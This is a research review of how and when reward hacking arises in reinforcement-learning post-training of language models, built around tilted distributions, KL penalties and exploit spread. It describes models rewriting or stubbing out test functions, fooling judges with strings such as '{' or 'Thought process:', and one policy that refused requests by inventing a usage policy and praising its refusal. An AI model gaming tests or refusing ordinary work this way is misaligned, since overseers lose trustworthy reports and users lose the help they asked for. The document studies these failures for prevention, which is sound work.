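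The best-of-N result is indirect evidence about whether a switch occurs. Reward rises with KL divergence along the frontier at a rate of β. During a switch, one route replaces another while λ stays fixed at λ*, so the frontier is a straight line with slope 1/λ*. Best-of-N can fall well below that line. In the earlier Gaussian example, it reaches an average reward of 2 where the optimum is 2.5. Monteiro Paes and colleagues saw no such shortfall, which is weak evidence against a sharp switch on these two tasks. The evidence is weak because the curves average over prompts, the best-of-N curves extend only to about 8 nats, and the pool of samples leaves out very rare exploits. The vertical axis also shows the reward being optimised, so the frontier would look just as good if the gains came from errors in that reward.

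Training sweeps need careful interpretation because PPO and GRPO fall short of the frontier. A policy below the frontier is not the tilted distribution with the same KL divergence, so neither that divergence nor the nominal β gives the λ to use in the crossover formula.

### Two recent sweeps of the KL penalty

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, adapted the 2022 design to language models that grade answers from 0 to 9. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold judge and trained smaller judges on its grades. In the penalty sweep, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a judge that graded without reasoning first, setting β to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1. All five runs showed similar reward hacking.

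This does not rule out a crossover. Taken at face value, the non-zero penalties correspond to values of λ from 1,000 down to 10. Even at λ = 10, an exploit worth 3 points more than a genuine answer would be more likely than that answer unless the initial odds against it were longer than 10¹³ to one. The whole sweep may therefore lie beyond the crossover, in which case only larger penalties would reveal it. These λ values are also unreliable, because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of sampled responses, which strengthens optimisation when the scores are close together. The published curves are plotted against training steps rather than KL divergence, and they don't show what share of responses took each route.

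Another experiment in the same paper shows why route shares matter. When the training judge did reason before grading, the gold judge's score kept rising, slowly at first and then much faster after roughly 700 to 1,000 steps. Liu and colleagues inspected about 100 outputs from the most successful policy and found that it consistently refused the request, invented a usage policy that forbade it, and praised its own refusal. The gold judge also gave this exploit high scores, so a chart of proxy reward, gold reward and KL divergence would have looked like a success.

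*The Persona Hierarchy Model* reports a penalty that stopped hacking. Without it, Qwen3-4B exploited the self-written test function in 42 to 55% of responses, depending on the system prompt. With the penalty set to β = 0.05, the rate was 0% under all four prompts. But the penalised model's accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's. Under the prompt used in training, accuracy was 38% before training, 45% after training without the penalty and 41% after training with it. The paper concludes that the penalty worked largely by preventing useful change.

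The crossover formula supports that reading. On a problem the model cannot solve, the exploit earns 3 points more than a failed attempt that compiles. At λ = 20, the exploit should dominate the optimum unless the odds against it are greater than 10²⁶ to one. GRPO's rescaling could lower that threshold, but it would still be enormous. The absence of hacking therefore suggests that training ended far from its optimum, not that the optimum favoured genuine solutions.

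The comparison has only two points, β = 0 and β = 0.05, so it cannot show the shape of a switch. The paper also tests four weights of a different penalty, which applies only when there is no system prompt and keeps the model close to its original behaviour. At the smallest weight, 0.01, hacking was already at or below 0.7%, except under a prompt that openly invited it. The paper has no measurements between weights of 0 and 0.01.

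### What would count as a switch

Convincing evidence would first require labelling responses by route and measuring each route's share on individual prompts, at several strengths inside the transition. On the same prompt, the error share should rise from near 0% to near 100% at a strength predicted beforehand from the two routes' reference probabilities and rewards. For trained policies, each run would have to continue until its shares settled, and raising and then lowering the strength would show whether the change reverses at the same point.

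Even that would establish only a crossover. To show a first-order transition, an experimenter would also have to vary the task size, for example by doubling the number of separately scored parts, and find that the width shrinks relative to λ* as the task grows. Halfway through the switch, responses should fall into two distinct groups with few in between.

None of the sweeps described here supplies this evidence. The persona study comes closest in one respect, because its environment identifies the exploit automatically and checks solutions against real tests. Running it at a dozen penalty weights between 0 and 0.05, and reporting results for each problem, would make it a proper sweep. For reward models, much of the necessary data already exists. Khalaf and colleagues used a public collection of 12,600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, all with gold scores. Labelling the highest-scoring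 responses by the kind of error they contain would give route shares for a wide range of N and λ without further training.

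## Checking whether a trained policy follows the tilted distribution

A calculated crossover predicts the result of training only if training ends near the tilted distribution. In the comparison described earlier, PPO and GRPO fell well short of the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence, so a developer has to check whether this condition holds for each training set-up.

The check compares predicted and measured route shares on the same prompts. The developer samples the reference policy, records each route's share and reward, applies the tilt and compares the result with samples from the trained policy. Taking logarithms of the tilt formula gives

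log [π(y) / π₀(y)] = λ r(y) − log Z.

If the policy follows the tilted distribution, a graph of each route's log change in probability against its reward should be a straight line. The slope is the λ that training reached, which may differ from 1/β. A line always fits two routes with different rewards, so agreement after fitting λ to them is no evidence. A test needs at least three different rewards, several prompts that share one λ, or routes with equal rewards, whose probabilities should change by the same factor at any λ.

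A flat reward curve is a poor substitute for this test. By the identity in the first section, a policy's objective is β KL(π‖π_λ) below its maximum. Suppose exploits make up 1% of accepted answers under the tilted distribution, but the trained policy produces only exploits. That policy is about 4.6 nats from the tilted distribution, yet at β = 0.001 its objective is only 0.005 below the maximum.

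### A test on two small agent tasks

Song and Zhu ran this kind of test on Qwen3.5-9B. In one task, the model chooses which of eight safety tests to run next on an office assistant. In the other, it chooses among 12 steps for auditing a heat-conduction calculation. The prompt lists the permitted next states, seven in the safety task and four in the physics task, but not their rewards. Each state has a fixed reward between 0 and 1, regardless of the previous state.

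They trained the model for eight rounds with β = 0.375, resetting the reference policy to the current policy after each round. If every round had reached its optimum, the final policy would have been the original reference policy tilted at λ = 8/0.375 ≈ 21.3.

The policies moved less than that. For two tilts of the same reference policy, the KL divergences between them in the two directions add up to the difference in λ times the difference in mean reward. Song and Zhu fitted this relation to pairs of rounds and found an effective β that was 3.04 times the nominal value in the safety task and 3.45 times in the physics task. After eight rounds, λ was therefore about 7.0 in the safety task and 6.2 in the physics task. Using the fitted values, they predicted how much each choice's probability would change from its initial value. The correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.76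 in the safety task and 0.89 in the physics task.

The fit does not guarantee this agreement, because it uses only one fitted number per task to account for 56 transitions in the safety task and 48 in the physics task over eight rounds. But almost any method that makes high-reward choices more common would produce a positive correlation. Without a competing prediction, such as one from a simulation of policy-gradient training, a correlation of 0.76 does not distinguish tilting from those other methods.

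The fit also uses the same rounds as the comparison, so it doesn't test whether anyone could predict the effective strength in advance. For a crossover at λ = 7, the switch would come in the third round of the safety task under the nominal settings, but in the eighth under the fitted scale.

Unfinished training probably explains most of this gap. The effective β was close to the nominal β when the nominal β was 1.5 or more. At those values, a round trained to its optimum changes the odds between two choices by at most a factor of two. The effective β was also close to the nominal β at 0.375 when Song and Zhu raised the product of learning rate and steps per round eightfold.

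Their data would allow a stricter test that needs no fitting. Across the eight starting points of the safety task, 18 pairs of choices have equal rewards. If training follows a tilt, the ratio of the two probabilities in each pair should stay at its initial value.

Neither task contained an exploit. Song and Zhu assigned priorities that served as the rewards, with no separate true reward from which these could differ, and the prompt listed every option. The results therefore don't show that a tilt would correctly predict the growth of an exploit that starts out a million times rarer than honest work.

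### Why tilting cannot favour one of two equally rewarded answers

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) starts from the rule that a tilt preserves the odds between equally rewarded responses to the same prompt, because it multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. The rule also holds for any series of updates that multiply each response's probability by a factor depending only on its reward.

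Li and colleagues define the hack fraction as the probability that an accepted response is wrong, calculated for each prompt and then averaged over prompts. When the grader only accepts or rejects, tilting does not change this fraction at any strength. If exploits displace equally rewarded correct answers on the same prompt, something other than equilibrium tilting must be the cause.

A rise in the overall rate of hacking does not show that the policy has departed from the tilted distribution, because tilting makes all accepted responses more common, including exploits. The share of exploits among accepted responses can also mislead if it pools different prompts. Suppose the reference policy passes one prompt half the time, always honestly, and another 1% of the time, half of those by cheating. Exploits then make up about 1% of all passes. A strong tilt makes the policy pass both prompts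 almost every time, so the pooled share rises to about 25%, even though the odds of an exploit relative to an honest pass have not changed on either prompt. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, tilting alone would raise the pooled share by 5.7 percentage points. Tilting leaves these odds unchanged only if exploits and honest passes receive exactly the same reward, including any formatting bonus or length penalty.

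The rule depends on the KL penalty, whose weight is β. Dymetman (2026) proves in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that as β approaches zero, the tilted distribution approaches the reference policy restricted to accepted responses. At β = 0, however, the objective scores that policy the same as one that passes every time by cheating. Dymetman also found that gradient ascent with a very small β could collapse onto a few responses even when the model was able to represent the optimum.

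Random rewards provide another test that doesn't require fitting λ. If the grader accepts every response with the same probability, all expected rewards are equal, so a tilt leaves the policy unchanged. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reviews experiments in which such rewards nevertheless produced large gains on a mathematics benchmark for Qwen-Math models, though not for several other model families. One disputed explanation is that the clipping rule in PPO-style training, which limits the size of each update, favours responses that are already likely.

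### The multiplication experiment

Li and colleagues trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. The only possible answers were the 100 two-digit strings from 00 to 99, so they could compute the probability of every answer at every step and measure departures from the tilted distribution exactly. On each problem, the grader accepted the correct product and one designated wrong string.

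They varied how many of the 64 problems accepted the same wrong string, from one (each problem accepted a different string) to all 64, while keeping the grader's error rate the same. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on examples that included a small proportion of the accepted wrong strings, which gave it an accuracy of 44% and a hack fraction of 0.128. They then ran reinforcement learning for 400 steps without a KL penalty, using ten random seeds for each condition.

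The hack fraction ended at 0.025 when every problem had its own wrong string and at 0.160 when all the problems shared one, with accuracies of 97% and 84% respectively. If training had acted as a tilt, the hack fraction would have stayed at 0.128 in every condition. These results use the smallest learning rate that came within 0.001 of the best final proxy reward, which a developer could choose without knowing the true answers.

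The fall to 0.025 is well established, but the rise to 0.160 is not. Its standard error is 0.050, and the median of the ten runs was 0.11, below the starting value. Whether the shared wrong string gained or lost depended on the learning rate, as the changes in hack fraction under Adam, a common optimiser, show:

| Learning rate | Different wrong string on each problem | Same wrong string on all problems |
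|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| 0.001 | −0.10 | +0.03 |
| 0.003 | −0.10 | +0.60 |
| 0.01 | +0.21 | +0.87 |
| 0.03 (training diverged in the shared case) | +0.33 | +0.65 |

At every learning rate in the table, the final hack fraction was higher when the problems shared a wrong string. Sampled GRPO and plain gradient descent gave the same ordering, except at one setting, where gradient descent diverged. But the sign of each change varied. In the shared condition, the final proxy reward rounded to 1.000 at learning rates of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.01, while the hack fraction ranged from 0.16 to almost 1.

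### How one prompt changes the answers to another

A tilt treats each prompt separately, but a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them. An update that makes an answer more likely on one prompt can therefore make it more likely on others. For training by small gradient steps on expected reward, Li and colleagues use a known formula for this effect:

d/dt log π(y|x) = (1/N) Σ Cov[r(x′, y′), K].

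The sum runs over all N prompts x′, and each covariance is over the policy's responses y′ to that prompt. K is the dot product of the gradients of log π(y|x) and log π(y′|x′). It is positive when an update that makes y′ more likely on x′ also makes y more likely on x. The term with x′ = x is the effect of training on x itself, and the other terms are nonzero only because prompts share parameters.

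Consider a wrong answer h whose gradients are similar across prompts, and let V be the policy's pass rate. A prompt that accepts h pushes it up in proportion to π(h)(1 − V), because h scores better than average there. A prompt that rejects h pushes it down in proportion to π(h)V. If h is equally likely on all prompts and the pass rate is the same everywhere, the net push has the sign of

u − V,

where u is the fraction of prompts that accept h. At a pass rate of 60%, an error accepted on every prompt gets a net push of +0.4 units, while one accepted on a quarter of prompts gets −0.35. The pass rate rises during training, so an error can spread early and decline later.

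Real prompts are less uniform, so the fraction u must weight prompts more heavily when the model is more likely to produce h and the gradients are more closely aligned. With these weights, this channel gave the correct sign of the cross-prompt effect for only 70% of individual prompts, but for 93% of averages over prompts. Other cross-prompt effects were about as large, so the formula explains the direction of the push but doesn't predict the final hack fraction.

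A control experiment supports sharing a model across problems as the cause. Li and colleagues trained a separate copy of the same transformer on each problem. With a shared model, the hack fraction rose by 0.021 for each doubling of the number of problems that accepted the same wrong string, compared with 0.002 for separate copies, where the confidence interval included zero.

Another control kept the initial model fixed and changed only the prompts on which the grader accepted the wrong string. That model produced the string about equally often on every prompt, and sharing suppressed it whenever the grader rejected it on some prompts. In the main experiment, initial training had taught the model to produce each wrong string mainly on the prompts where the grader accepted it, so the other prompts did less to suppress it. An auditor therefore needs to know where the model already makes an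 error as well as where the grader accepts it.

Li and colleagues also compared two repairs to a grader that accepted both kinds of error. One removed the wrong string shared by all the problems, and the other removed the same number of problem-specific errors. Accuracy after training was 99% with the first and 91% with the second, and the gap was 38 percentage points at the next higher learning rate.

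Even without parameter sharing across prompts, a trained policy may not follow the tilted distribution. The equation from Sinha and colleagues implies that if an exploit starts out more probable than an equally rewarded correct answer, the gap can widen through training on that prompt alone.

### Evidence from language models

Tilting a distribution by reward preserves the relative odds of outputs with equal reward, and Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found little departure from those odds during training. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct for 400 GRPO steps on 250 programming tasks, with no KL penalty and about three tests per task. A program counted as a false positive if it passed those tests but failed a much larger set. False positives made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, with no detectable trend.

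Before training, Zhang also drew 16 samples per task and measured the share of passing samples that were false positives. The rank correlation between this share and the share during training was 0.80. In two other model families, the overall share stayed flat or fell. These results fit the equal-reward rule, but the test is fairly weak. Training raised the first model's pass rate on held-out tasks by less than 3 percentage points, so the policy may not have moved far enough for a departure from the rule to show.

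In *Countdown-Code*, by contrast, some models abandoned correct solutions for cheating. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because Zhang's false positives are specific to individual tasks, whereas rewriting the test file works on every prompt. In their formula, u is 1 for that exploit, which exceeds any pass rate below 100%, so every prompt reinforces it. This would explain how cheating could displace honest work without earning a higher reward, but nobody has measured the relevant gradients in either set of models.

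### When the tilted distribution is a fair model

The tilted distribution describes training best when the penalty is strong enough to affect the policy and training runs long enough to converge. When each multiplication problem had its own wrong string, raising β to 0.3 returned the hack fraction to its starting value, as the equal-reward rule predicts. The higher β also lowered accuracy from 98% to 82%, because training without the penalty had suppressed errors.

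*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in Qwen2.5-0.5B. With a penalty of β = 0.3, an index of diversity among correct answers was 0.93 on a planning task, close to the initial model's 0.91. On a mathematical task, the model trained with the same penalty had a 21% chance of solving a problem in eight attempts, compared with 82% for a method that replays solutions found earlier.

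Even with a KL penalty towards the initial policy, training can take impractically long to reach the optimum. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, construct a problem on which the initial policy gives the best response at least one time in six. Policy-gradient training first makes that response extremely rare, even as the average reward rises, and then needs exponentially many steps to recover. This happens even with exact gradients, and at any penalty strength.

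The earlier three-route example shows how such a reversal can begin. If each route has its own adjustable score, gradient ascent on expected reward raises that score at a rate equal to the route's probability multiplied by its reward advantage over the current mean. The mean reward starts at 0.1, so the genuine route's score initially rises at 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the exploit's at 10⁻⁷ × 2.9. The exploit therefore becomes less likely relative to genuine solutions, although its reward is three times as large. Under a tilt, its odds relative to them would instead grow by a factor of e², or about 7.4, for each unit increase in λ.

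Huang and colleagues show that training can avoid this problem by using a strong penalty and repeatedly resetting the reference to the latest policy, so that each round is a small step that training can complete. Song and Zhu's training had the same structure, which may be one reason a tilt described it fairly well.

When the penalty is weak or absent, rewards are equal, the learning rate is large, or an exploit works on many prompts, the tilted distribution is only a baseline. It gives the route shares that training would produce if it only reweighted responses by reward. Any difference from those shares measures the effect of the training dynamics.

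A short pilot run can show which case applies if it measures several routes, at least two of them with equal rewards, on a few dozen prompts. If the log changes in probability fall on lines with a common slope and the odds between the equally rewarded routes stay the same, the developer can use the crossover formula with that slope as λ. If those odds shift by much more than sampling error, the calculated crossover is not a sound basis for setting β.

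## Telling late discovery of an exploit from a change in the favoured route

The first section gave two possible causes of sudden hacking. Either optimisation only gradually became strong enough to favour the exploit, or the exploit would have been rewarded from the first step but the policy almost never produced it. The crossover formula gives the timing only in the first case. In the second, the timing depends on how fast training makes an initially rare behaviour more common.

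### How long a rare exploit takes to spread

Suppose that there are two routes, and let q be the exploit's share of responses. As in the gradient-ascent example of the previous section, each route's score changes at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage over the mean reward. Write Δ for r_H − r_G, the exploit's net advantage. The mean reward is r_G + qΔ, so the exploit's score rises at q(1 − q)Δ and the genuine route's score falls at the same rate. The log-odds between the routes is the difference between their scores, which gives

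d/dt log[q/(1 − q)] = 2q(1 − q)Δ,

in units of time that absorb the learning rate. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive a law of the same form for GRPO, with an extra factor for the way GRPO rescales rewards.

A rare exploit therefore holds back its own growth. At 0.1% of responses, its log-odds rise at about a tenth of the speed they would at 1%. Solving the equation gives the time from an initial share q₀ to a share of one half:

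T = [1/q₀ − 1/(1 − q₀) + 2 log((1 − q₀)/q₀)] / (2Δ).

For a rare exploit, the first term dominates and T is close to 1/(2q₀Δ).

Under ideal tilting, the exploit's log-odds rise by Δ per unit of λ, however rare the exploit is. If λ increases at a constant rate c, the exploit's probability reaches one half at time log((1 − q₀)/q₀)/(cΔ). Rad and colleagues obtain this second law by making each training step the exact optimum of a KL-penalised objective centred on the current policy. This is the accumulated tilting described in the first section. The table sets Δ and c to 1.

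| Initial share of the exploit | Time to 50%, policy gradient | Time to 50%, rising λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 54 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 506 | 6.9 |
| 0.01% | 5,009 | 9.2 |

The two columns use different units of time, so only the pattern down each column matters. Making the exploit ten times rarer multiplies the delay by about ten under policy gradient, but adds a constant 2.3 under a rising λ.

Late discovery also makes the onset look more sudden than a change in the favoured route does. Under policy gradient, an exploit with an initial share of 0.1% takes 89% of the delay to reach 1%. The rise from 10% to 90% then takes 13.3 units, less than 3% of the delay. Under a rising λ, the same rise takes 4.4 units, or 64% of the delay. A long quiet period followed by a rapid takeover can therefore occur without a phase transition or any change in the reward or the penalty.

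The number of exploits that the policy must sample before reaching a given share is much less sensitive to rarity. While q is small, the log-odds grow by 2Δ times the sum of q over time, which is proportional to the number of exploits sampled so far. Starting from 0.01% instead of 0.1% therefore requires only a few more exploits, although the policy initially samples them at a tenth of the rate.

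These equations treat q as a smooth quantity, but a real run draws a limited number of responses. At 256 responses per step, an exploit with a probability of one in a million first appears after about 3,900 steps on average, and has only a 7% chance of appearing within 300 steps. The standard deviation of this wait is about equal to its mean, so two runs that differ only in their random seed could start hacking at very different times, or one might never start.

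### What lengthens or shortens the delay

GRPO divides rewards by each group's standard deviation, which can shorten the delay. If the exploit is the only response that earns anything, this standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)) in a very large group. The log-odds then grow at a rate proportional to √q, and a tenfold rarer exploit takes only about three times as long. But groups typically have 8 or 16 responses, and an exploit much rarer than one per group is nearly always alone when it appears. Its advantage is then the same however rare it is (2.6 in a group of eight), so the delay again grows as 1/q.

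A third route can delay the exploit far more. The previous section showed how failed attempts lower the mean reward, so that honest solutions initially gain on a rarer but better-paid exploit. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, work out when this stops. Once the second-best action dominates, the best action gains on it only if the ratio of the best action's probability to the worst's is at least

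(r₂ − r₃) / [2(r₁ − r₂)],

where the rewards run from best to worst. In an example with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, the policy starts with 1% on the best action, 5% on the second and 94% on the worst. Policy gradient first drifts towards the second-best action and needs more than 7,000 iterations to escape.

In the three-route example, the rewards are 3, 1 and 0, so the exploit starts to catch up with honest solutions only when it is at least a quarter as common as failures. With exact gradients and a separate score for each route, the exploit's probability first falls from 10⁻⁷ to roughly 10⁻¹². No practical run would find it again, although a tilt would favour it from λ = 6.9. Mei and Osband treat this delay as a defect and propose an update that largely removes it. With a flawed grader, that update would also help a rare exploit spread.

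The equations also assume that training changes how often each route occurs without changing the routes themselves. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) made this roughly true of a language model by fine-tuning Gemma 3 1B to respond to multiple-choice questions as either "Alice" or "Bob", with about equal probability. Alice answers questions that carry one label and refuses those with another, and Bob does the reverse. Reinforcement learning on only the label Alice answers raised her share to nearly 100%, and accuracy on the other label fell from 40% to zero. This supports treating a route as a unit that training selects, but it is weak evidence about delays because both routes started out common.

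### Which loophole a policy finds first

The clearest evidence on timing comes from *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026). The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with a language model as the only judge. Language-model judges sometimes accept answers with no mathematical content, such as a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim that the answer is correct. Lyu and colleagues studied 14 such patterns and asked which one a policy would exploit first.

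Their predictor is exposure, which is the policy's rate of producing a pattern times the judge's rate of accepting it. They measured production by sampling the policy before training, and acceptance by submitting each pattern as the answer to 471 problems. Each training step has 256 responses, so exposure times 256 is the expected number of rewarded exploits per step. Their figures use this scale.

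The untouched policy produced the patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so even a judge that accepted them all would have rewarded fewer than 0.03 responses per step. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns in the 2,000 examples for a short round of fine-tuning. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and these shares rotated across three seeds so that every pattern had each share once. This separated how often the policy produced a pattern from how readily a judge accepted it.

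The 36 main runs used seven judges. Four judges each graded runs on hard and easy problems, with three seeds per difficulty, for a total of 24 runs. Three more judges, held back to test whether the result transferred, each graded three runs on hard problems. The last three runs were controls without planted patterns. Every run lasted 300 steps with no KL penalty. Lyu and colleagues dated an exploit's onset to the first of two successive evaluations in which the rate of wrong but accepted answers of that type was at least 5 percentage points above its starting level.

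Exploitation began in 12 runs, and in all of them the first pattern to take off was the one with the highest exposure. It was also the pattern the judge accepted most readily in six of those runs, but the one the policy produced most often in only two. In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 rewarded responses per step took off. The three control runs had no exploitation.

The timing fits the policy-gradient law. Across the 12 first onsets, the slope of log onset step against log exposure was −1.03, so doubling the exposure roughly halved the delay. The fitted line puts onset at about step 144 for an exposure of 1.92 and step 70 for an exposure of 3.84. A logarithmic law would give a much flatter relationship. If the policy's rate of producing a pattern fell from 4% to 0.8%, the delay would be five times as long under the policy-gradient law but only 1.5 times as long under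 the logarithmic one. The winning patterns had collected between 234 and 804 rewarded responses before onset, a fairly narrow range, as the equation predicts.

The evidence for the inverse law is good but not conclusive. Over all 14 onsets in the main runs, including two later ones, the rank correlation of onset step with exposure was −0.84. Its rank correlation with a logarithmic growth time, based on the pattern's rarity and acceptance advantage, was only somewhat weaker, at 0.73. The 12 runs also started from only three fine-tuned policies. The result holds for one training recipe, and *SimHack* (2026) finds that a higher initial hacking rate need not bring an earlier onset when recipes differ.

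Lyu and colleagues ran two further experiments to test predictions they had recorded before training. In the first, they repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one of the patterns, and exposure correctly predicted the next winner in three of them. In the second, they planted only two patterns per run, in a combined 3 to 3.8% of examples, and chose pairs for which exposure and one of its two factors predicted different winners. Exposure correctly predicted the winner in all six runs. Every onset fell within its predicted 90% window, but at only 62 to 73% of the central estimate.

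### Why the exploits spread only on hard problems

Exploitation began on the hard problems in 7 of the 12 matched pairs of runs, but never on the easy ones, even for patterns with exposures as high as 9.4. The judges accepted the planted patterns equally often in both pools, about 14.7% of the time, so exposure cannot explain the difference.

The explanation is that a pattern's advantage depends on how often the judge accepts the other responses. In the first ten steps, the vulnerable judges accepted 61 to 67% of all responses to easy problems but only 19 to 23% of those to hard ones. A pattern that the judge accepts 60% of the time is therefore far better than the average response to a hard problem and slightly worse than the average response to an easy one. GRPO's rescaling increases the difference, and each accepted exploit received about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard problems as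 on easy ones. When Lyu and colleagues replaced the acceptance rate in the exposure score with the pattern's rescaled advantage over the average response, the new score separated exploited from unexploited patterns even better.

This result combines the two explanations. On hard problems the exploit was already favoured, and its exposure determined how soon it spread. On easy problems the policy produced the exploit regularly, but the reward did not favour it enough for it to spread. Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with randomly corrupted rewards on programming tasks, where wrong programs are plentiful from the start and so do not need to be discovered. Accuracy rose when the grader accepted correct programs more often than wrong ones and fell when it accepted wrong ones more often, so the direction depended only on which kind earned more reward.

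Even on hard problems, a tilt of the starting policy does not explain why the exploits took over. Lyu and colleagues chose problems that the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and the judges they checked were 93 to 99% accurate on the policy's ordinary answers. On most of these problems, a correct solution would therefore earn about as much reward as an accepted exploit and be several times more common under the starting policy. Tilting the policy separately on each prompt would keep it more common. The exploits probably took over because the same short string works on many problems, whereas each correct solution works on only one. This would be the same effect of shared parameters seen in the multiplication experiment.

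### When a better-accepted exploit takes over

Exposure before training predicted which exploit spread first, but not which spread later. In six runs a second exploit spread after the first, and in each case the judge accepted it more often than the first. Lyu and colleagues attribute this order to the rising average acceptance rate. At the start, the judge accepts about a fifth of responses, so many patterns have above-average acceptance rates, and the one with the highest exposure spreads first. Once that pattern fills most of each group, the average approaches that pattern's acceptance rate, and only a pattern with a higher rate can still spread.

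This is the closest observed case to a switch by reward, because a rarer route with a higher reward displaces a more common one. Four of the two-pattern runs can be roughly compared with the crossover formula. The table uses each pattern's acceptance rate as its reward, along with the production rates measured before training.

| Judge and seed | First exploit (acceptance) | Rival (acceptance) | Rival's initial rarity | Calculated λ* | First onset | Rival's onset |
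|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, seed 0 | Claim of authority (61%) | Claim of a proof (90%) | 3.6 times rarer | 4.4 | Step 60 | None |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, seed 1 | Claim of authority (61%) | Claim of a proof (90%) | 5.5 times rarer | 5.9 | Step 50 | Step 70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, seed 0 | "{" (69%) | "Thought process:" (86%) | 3.7 times rarer | 7.7 | Step 40 | Step 50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, seed 1 | "{" (69%) | "Thought process:" (86%) | 4.6 times rarer | 9.0 | Step 40 | Step 170 |

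In the runs where the rival exploit took off, it had replaced the first exploit by step 300. Under the 7B judge, the run with the lower crossover had the earlier takeover, as a tilt would predict. But the run with the lowest crossover overall was the only one with no takeover. In that run, the policy stopped producing the rival before the rival's higher acceptance rate could help it spread. A tilt never eliminates a route this way. So even a switch driven by reward depended on the policy continuing to sample the higher-reward exploit.

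### Biases that a policy finds early, late or never

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found similar differences in timing without planting anything in the policy. They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following and health questions, with a bonus for responses that had a chosen feature, such as particular words, a fixed format, a blessing or self-praise. Hacking began between steps 68 and 478 in six of the eight combinations of feature and question type. It never began in the other two, and they suspect this was because the feature was too rare.

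In the first 60 steps, before any hacking, they measured how strongly each feature correlated with good answers. Within each set of questions, the features most strongly correlated with good answers were the first to increase sharply. Training on the legitimate task made those features more common as a side effect, but it didn't do this for self-praise. The pattern held when they changed the bonus from 0.5 to 0.3 or 1.0, although onset came earlier with larger bonuses.

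The format bonus result fits neither simple equation. Both predict faster growth when the reward gap is larger, but the share of high-scoring responses with the required format took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus. GRPO's rescaling could cancel part of the effect of a larger gap, but Wang and colleagues suggest that the format was hard to produce. When asked directly for the format, the model produced it only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A policy may therefore need time to learn to carry out an exploit after finding it.

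### A retreat and a rebound

The distinction between attempting an exploit and carrying it out matters for a pattern that Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, observed in Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B. The models worked on medium and hard programming problems and could rewrite the function that tested their code. Training had three phases, which appeared with all five random seeds for both models:

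- In roughly the first 10 steps, many responses rewrote the tests but failed, because the new tests contained checks that the models' own programs could not pass.
- From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly attempted honest solutions, with little success.
- After about step 25, they returned to rewriting the tests, but replaced the checks with print statements that always passed. This version soon dominated.

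Whether this rebound counts as late discovery or a change in the favoured route depends on how the route is defined. If the route is rewriting the tests, the policy sampled it heavily from the first step, dropped it when it earned little reward and returned to it when it earned more. If the route is replacing the checks with print statements, late discovery is the natural explanation. The second definition is better because the early rewrites seldom earned high reward. Measuring how often the working version appeared during the first 25 steps would settle the question.

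Wu and Tang also varied how much legitimate solutions could compete with the exploit. Given easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them legitimately and never rebounded, while Llama, which solved fewer, still rebounded. They then limited how many correct responses, out of the 256 responses generated at each step, could contribute to the update. Lowering the limit from 50 to 10 shortened the honest phase and made the rebound happen earlier in both models.

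In this experiment, the limit doesn't change the starting policy, the grader's rewards or the KL penalty (β = 0.001), so the tilted distribution for those rewards is the same at every limit. Yet the onset moved. One could object that ignoring some correct responses effectively lowers the reward for honest work. Either way, the timing depended on both how strongly training reinforced the alternative and how rare the exploit was.

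A policy can produce an exploit for some time before the exploit becomes common, as a related environment shows. In *Steering RL Training* (ariaw, Engels and Nanda, 2025), Qwen3-4B could also overwrite its test function. Before training, it hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of responses, or about one response every four steps at the batch size used. Cheating overtook correct solutions after 80 to 100 steps in all observed runs. At the initial rate, the policy would have made about 20 attempts by step 80, so most of the delay came after the first attempt, while hacking slowly became more frequent.

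### Traces of hacking in the fine-tuning data

*Countdown-Code*, the arithmetic environment from the first section, also tests discovery, by changing what a model sees before reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues had found that training on examples of which about 1.2% showed cheating could make previously resistant models hack persistently. To check whether the proportion of cheating mattered, they built sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% showed cheating, and trained three small models on each set.

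Hacking started later in the 5% condition than in the other two for all three models. In Llama-3.2-3B, all three conditions eventually reached a hacking rate of about 80%, so the dose affected only the delay. Late discovery would produce this pattern, whereas a tilt with equal rewards would preserve the different starting odds. But in the two Qwen models, the 5% condition also levelled off lower, at about 19% in one and 40% in the other, against 45 to 52% at the higher doses. Those runs may have stopped before the exploit finished spreading, or honest work may have competed more strongly with it. Three doses are too few to tell whether the delay follows an inverse or a logarithmic law.

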